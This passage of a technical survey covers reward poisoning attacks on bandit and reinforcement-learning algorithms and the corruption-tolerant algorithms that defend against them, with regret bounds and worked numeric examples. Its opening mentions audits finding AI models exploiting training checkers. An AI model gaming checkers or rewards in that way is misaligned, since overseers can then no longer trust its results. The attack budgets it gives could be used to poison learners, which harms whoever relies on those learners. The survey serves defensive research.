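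They also note that nobody has yet studied how checker errors affect the training of agents over long tasks. The evidence comes from audits of the checkers, including one that found exploit rates between 0 and 22.3 percent across 13 leading models. Most of the theory for Markov decision processes requires a small number of states or known features, but a coding agent's state includes the contents of every file it can change.

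The bandit calculation can mislead when actions affect later rewards. Suppose X and Y are first steps in a longer task, annotators judge each step on its own, and the agent maximises the sum of the resulting rewards. With 80 percent of labels favouring X, its immediate advantage is 1.39. If X also leads to a state worth 2 more than the state after Y, flipping 35 percent of all labels from X to Y leaves X ahead by 1.80, although the same attack reversed the preference in the bandit. If Y instead leads to a state worth 1 more than the state after X, flipping 7 percent is enough to make Y the better choice.

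## Learning algorithms that tolerate corrupted rewards

The defence of Banihashem and colleagues assumes that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible, and intrinsic robustness depends on the environment and the target. The algorithms in this section assume only that the total corruption C, the sum of all changes to the rewards, is limited. Their regret bounds grow with C, so a little tampering reduces the learner's reward only a little. Standard algorithms such as UCB lack this guarantee.

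Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced the problem for bandits in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. One of their examples is click fraud, where a bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it. Corruption can also be innocent, as when building work next door makes a restaurant temporarily unpleasant.

### Leaving room for false rewards

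The starting point is Successive Elimination, which pulls the arms in turn and drops those that look clearly worse. By falsifying the first few hundred rewards, an attacker can make the algorithm drop the best arm, and it never pulls a dropped arm again.

If the learner knows C, the remedy is simple. Changes that total C can move the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the learner adds this amount to its margin of error, which becomes

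√[ln(2KT/δ)/n] + C/n

for K arms, T rounds and a failure probability δ. It drops an arm only when the difference between two averages exceeds both margins together.

The table below applies this rule to the earlier two-arm example, with mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.3 and a million rounds. It uses δ = 0.05 and assumes that, apart from the attack, each arm's average reward equals its mean. The allowance is the value of C that the learner prepares for.

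| Allowance | Actual corruption | Pulls of the worse arm | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 290 | 150 |
| 0 | 650 | 999,000 | 500,000 |
| 6,600 | 0 | 29,000 | 15,000 |
| 6,600 | 6,600 | at most 43,000 | at most 22,000 |
| 6,600 | 40,000 | 950,000 | 475,000 |

In the second and last rows, the attacker turns every reward from the better arm into 0 until the learner drops it. The allowance makes this attack require about sixty times as much corruption, but it also reduces the learner's reward by 15,000 when nobody attacks.

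Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme bounded the regret of this algorithm by a term of order C/Δ for each arm, where Δ is the arm's gap to the best one. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, improved the bound to order

Σ (log T)/Δ + KC.

Their proof shows that the corruption adds only about C/Δ pulls of each worse arm, and each of those pulls loses Δ.

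### When the learner does not know C

The amount of corruption is rarely known in advance, so the main algorithm of Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme runs about log₂ T copies of the elimination algorithm, called layers. In each round it picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so that layer receives that share of the corruption on average. If the total corruption C is 100, layer 7 runs in one round out of 128 and receives less than one unit on average. Layer 7 learns slowly but reliably, so when it drops an arm, all the faster layers must drop it too.

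In the two-arm example, layer 7 needs about 500 pulls of each arm to reach a decision, which takes roughly 130,000 rounds. Because the proof must cover the case where the faster layers are wrong all that time, the regret bound multiplies C by K/Δ and by logarithmic factors for every worse arm.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It works in epochs:

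1. Start with an estimated gap of 1 for every arm.
2. In each epoch, plan λ/(estimated gap)² pulls of each arm, where λ is a constant that depends on K, T and δ. Draw the arm at random in every round, in proportion to these numbers.
3. At the end of the epoch, compute each arm's average from that epoch alone.
4. Subtract a sixteenth of each arm's old estimated gap from its average, and take the highest result as the benchmark.
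5. Set each arm's new estimated gap to the benchmark minus its average, but never below 2^(−m) after epoch m.

In the two-arm example, λ is about 9,000. The algorithm plans 9,000 pulls of each arm in the first epoch and 36,000 in the second. After the second epoch, the estimated gap is 0.25 for the better arm and 0.47 for the worse one, so the algorithm plans 144,000 pulls of the better arm and 41,000 of the worse one for the third. False rewards in one epoch can distort the plan for the next, but the algorithm doesn't use them after that.

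With high probability, the regret is at most of order

KC + Σ (log T)/Δ × log[(K/δ) log T].

BARBAR's constants are large. Without any corruption, it pulls the worse arm in this example about 126,000 times in a million rounds, whereas the standard bound for UCB1 is about 440 pulls. The factor of 1,024 inside λ simplifies the proof, and a practical version would presumably use a much smaller factor.

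Gupta and colleagues also show that the KC term is accurate for their algorithm. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the adversary reports 0 for the good arm throughout an epoch of about C rounds. All the arms then look equal, so the algorithm pulls each of them on the order of C times in the next epoch. Wang, Zuo and colleagues cite a later bound whose corruption term is C rather than KC.

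No algorithm can guarantee regret below order C, where C is the total corruption. Suppose one arm always pays 0 and the other always pays 1, and an adversary swaps their rewards with probability one half in each of the first 2C rounds. The total corruption is about C. During those rounds the two arms look identical to the learner, so it can only guess and loses about C in reward.

### Two ways of counting corruption

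Liu and Shroff proved that an attacker can control any learner whose regret is logarithmic, using total corruption of order log T. BARBAR's regret is nearly logarithmic when C is 0, yet according to its regret bound, corruption of order log T adds very little to its regret. The two results are compatible because their definitions of corruption differ.

In the model of Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, the adversary knows the probability that the learner will pull each arm, but must set the false rewards for all arms before the learner chooses one. The total corruption, C, is the sum of the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, whether or not the learner pulls that arm. To lower the better arm's mean from 0.8 to 0.2 over a million rounds, the adversary must take 0.6 off its reward in every round, so C is 600,000. BARBAR's regret bound then exceeds the most the learner could lose,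 so it gives no useful guarantee. An attacker who sees the action first changes the reward only when the learner pulls the better arm, for a total change of about 6,600 against UCB1.

The figure of 600,000 holds only if the adversary can't predict the learner's choice. UCB1 does not choose at random, so an adversary who knows the past rewards can work out which arm it will pull next and change only that arm's reward. The adversary then needs about 6,600 by either count.

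Choosing arms at random protects the learner from an attacker who can't see the choices, because much of the corruption falls on rounds in which the targeted arm isn't pulled. Suppose BARBAR pulls an arm in 38,000 of an epoch's 612,000 rounds. An attacker who can't see the choices and spreads changes totaling 6,600 evenly over the epoch shifts that arm's average reward by about 0.01. An attacker who sees them can put the whole 6,600 into the 38,000 rounds in which the arm is pulled and shift the average by 0.17.

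Regret can be measured using either the true rewards or the corrupted ones. Exp3, an algorithm for rewards that need not follow any fixed distribution, has regret of order √T over T rounds whatever the adversary does, but this regret compares the learner with the arm that was best according to the corrupted rewards. If the adversary has made the worse arm look better, a learner that always pulls it has no regret by this measure but loses true reward in proportion to T. Gupta and colleagues argue that true rewards are what matter in cases such as click fraud and fake reviews.

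### An attacker who sees the action first

Against this stronger attacker, C counts only changes to rewards that the learner receives. The elimination algorithm with a known allowance still works, because its margin of C/n does not depend on whether the attacker acts before or after the learner chooses. BARBAR and the layered algorithm lose their guarantees because they rely on random choice.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues prove that every algorithm can lose reward on the order of KC, where K is the number of arms and C is the total amount by which the attacker can change the rewards. Suppose one of ten arms pays 0.1 per pull and the rest pay nothing. An attacker with C = 100 can hide the good arm by reporting 0 for its first 1,000 pulls. After 5,000 rounds, at least five arms have had no more than 1,000 pulls each, and the good arm may be among them. If it is, the learner has spent at least 4,000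 rounds on arms that pay nothing and lost at least 400, or four times C.

A second lower bound, adapted from earlier papers, links robustness to ordinary performance. If an algorithm has regret R when nobody attacks, an attacker can make it fail with a total change of order R. The better an algorithm performs without an attack, the smaller the change needed to make it fail. It follows that if a learner that doesn't know C has regret at most of order √T + C^b, then b must be at least 2.

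This rule also applies to a learner that knows C. Its allowance for corruption raises its regret to order KC even without an attack, which was 15,000 in the two-arm example, and an attacker with a budget a few times that large defeats it. The advantage of knowing C is that the learner can choose how much extra regret to accept in exchange for protection.

When the total corruption C is unknown, one algorithm by Wang, Zuo and colleagues uses phases that double in length. Its allowance for corruption starts at √T/K and later halves with each phase. With two arms and a million rounds, the allowance stays at 500 until a phase lasts about 1,000 rounds, then falls to 1 by the last phase. A small allowance is less risky in a long phase because the same amount of corruption has less effect on an average over more rounds. If the attacker causes the algorithm to drop the best arm in a late phase, an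 arm that is almost as good remains, and the total loss from such mistakes is of order KC².

Another of their algorithms runs several learners that assume different values of C and uses a second bandit algorithm to choose among them. The table compares the bounds, ignoring logarithms. The last column gives the corruption at which each bound reaches T, assuming two arms, a million rounds, and all constants equal to 1.

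| Adversary | Does the learner know C? | Regret | Bound reaches T at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits first | No | √(KT) + KC | 500,000 |
| Sees the action | Yes | √(KT) + KC | 500,000 |
| Sees the action | No, phases | √(KT) + KC² | 700 |
| Sees the action | No, choice of learners | √(KC) × T^(2/3) | 5,000 |

The last algorithm tolerates more corruption than the phased one, but its bound for small C is about ten times as high. Wang, Zuo and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them when even a rough estimate of C is unavailable.

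Linear bandits show the same pattern. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the regret grows linearly with C if the learner knows C. If the learner doesn't, the guarantee fails once C reaches order √T. Up to logarithmic factors, this limit is unavoidable for any algorithm with the best possible regret on uncorrupted rewards. The two-stage attack on linear bandits exploits it. Researchers have also extended corruption-tolerant algorithms to arms connected in a graph, to comparisons between pairs of arms and, in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025), to ranked lists of items.

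### Episodes and unknown transitions

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to episodic MDPs. Here C is the number of corrupted episodes, and the adversary may change both the rewards and the transitions in those episodes. The adversary sees the learner's randomised policy before each episode, but not the actions that will be drawn from it.

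Unknown transitions make the problem harder in two ways. A false transition can do more damage than a false reward for the same step, because it may make a worthless state appear to lead to the goal and so raise the estimated value of every state that leads to it. The learner also must reach a state before it can collect data there, and an elimination algorithm that picks at random among the remaining actions would almost never reach a distant state.

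Optimistic planning solves the travel problem but is easy to corrupt. The algorithm of Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, SUPERVISED.C, combines it with the layers from the bandit version:

1. Each layer estimates the rewards and transitions twice, once from all episodes and once from the small random share assigned to that layer. It adds a bonus for uncertainty and for the corruption it should tolerate, and uses whichever estimate gives the lower upper bound.
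2. Starting with the slowest, each layer rules out actions that are clearly worse than another and passes the remaining ones to the next faster layer.
3. Each layer plans optimistically, using only the actions it has received.
4. An episode begins in the fastest layer. Before every step, there is a small chance of switching to a slower layer, and the episode never switches back.
5. The data from the episode go to the last layer used.

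The switching addresses a problem that bandits do not have. A corrupted fast layer may lead the agent into states that a slow layer's own policy would never visit, so the slow layer could not correct the fast layer's mistakes there. Taking over in the middle of an episode lets the slow layer collect data in those states.

For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total, the regret is at most of order

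(C + 1) × [min(√(SAT), G) + AS(C + S)],

multiplied by a power of H and logarithms. G measures how hard the best actions are to tell apart, and can be small when bad actions are much worse than good ones. The more detailed version of the bound contains the term H⁶AS²C. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, this is about 3 million for a single corrupted episode, before a logarithmic factor in the thousands. Over a million episodes, the learner can lose at most 5 million, so the guarantee only becomes useful over far longer runs.

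SUPERVISED.C also protects against more than reward poisoning. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a concurrent method for corrupted rewards and uncorrupted transitions has a better bound unless C is small.

Later methods improved on the factor C + 1. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues report that Wei and Luo obtained regret of order √(LT) in environments that change L times. Each corrupted episode counts as two changes, so the regret grows with the square root of C. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) improved how the regret depends on C when the best actions are clearly better than the rest, but its exploration method takes too long to compute. This is the robust algorithm that Rangi and colleagues cite. Its regret against an attacker who sees the actions is of order √T + C², the same form as for bandits.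 *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) runs learners that assume different amounts of corruption and checks whether the rewards they collect are consistent with those assumptions.

### Paying for some true rewards

All these guarantees fail if the attacker can falsify every reward. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* lets the learner see a limited number of true rewards through an audit or a secure channel.

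The simplest algorithm there, Secure-ETC, first explores the arms and verifies every reward. Once it has found the best arm with a failure probability of 1/T, it pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores the rewards. The attacker can then falsify whatever he likes without any effect. The expected number of checks is at most of order

Σ (log T)/Δ², summed over the worse arms,

and the regret is as low as without an attack. In the two-arm example, the elimination rule with no allowance for corruption needs about 930 checks in a million rounds.

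Committing to one arm is safe only if the true means stay fixed, and on a news site they would change. If two arms are almost equal, Secure-ETC may also keep exploring and using checks until the run ends. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, mixes exploration and exploitation throughout and needs a number of checks of the same order.

On the order of log T checks are also necessary to keep the regret at order log T. With fewer, an attacker can push the regret above that order, though it might still be far below T.

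The number of checks needed depends on the gaps between the arms' mean rewards, which the learner does not know. If the learner is limited to B checks and the attacker is unlimited, worst-case regret is at least on the order of T√(K/B), because B checks are too few to distinguish arms whose means differ by less than about √(K/B). With two arms and 930 checks, this is about 46,000 over a million rounds, ignoring the constant. The gap in this worst case is about 0.05, while 930 checks are enough for a gap of 0.5. If each check counts as one unit of lost reward, the total of regret and checks is at least on the order of T^(2/3), or 10,000 here.

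Limited checks are more useful when the attacker is limited too. Secure-BARBAR verifies the first B/K pulls of each arm, then runs like BARBAR but corrects any later average that strays too far from the verified one. Against an adversary who commits first, the regret due to corruption is of order min(C, T/√B), ignoring logarithms and factors of K. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, this bound stops growing once the corruption C exceeds about 10,000.

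A similar method works against an attacker who sees the action first, if the learner knows C. The paper leaves open whether limited checks can help as much when C is unknown and does not extend verification to reinforcement learning with several states.
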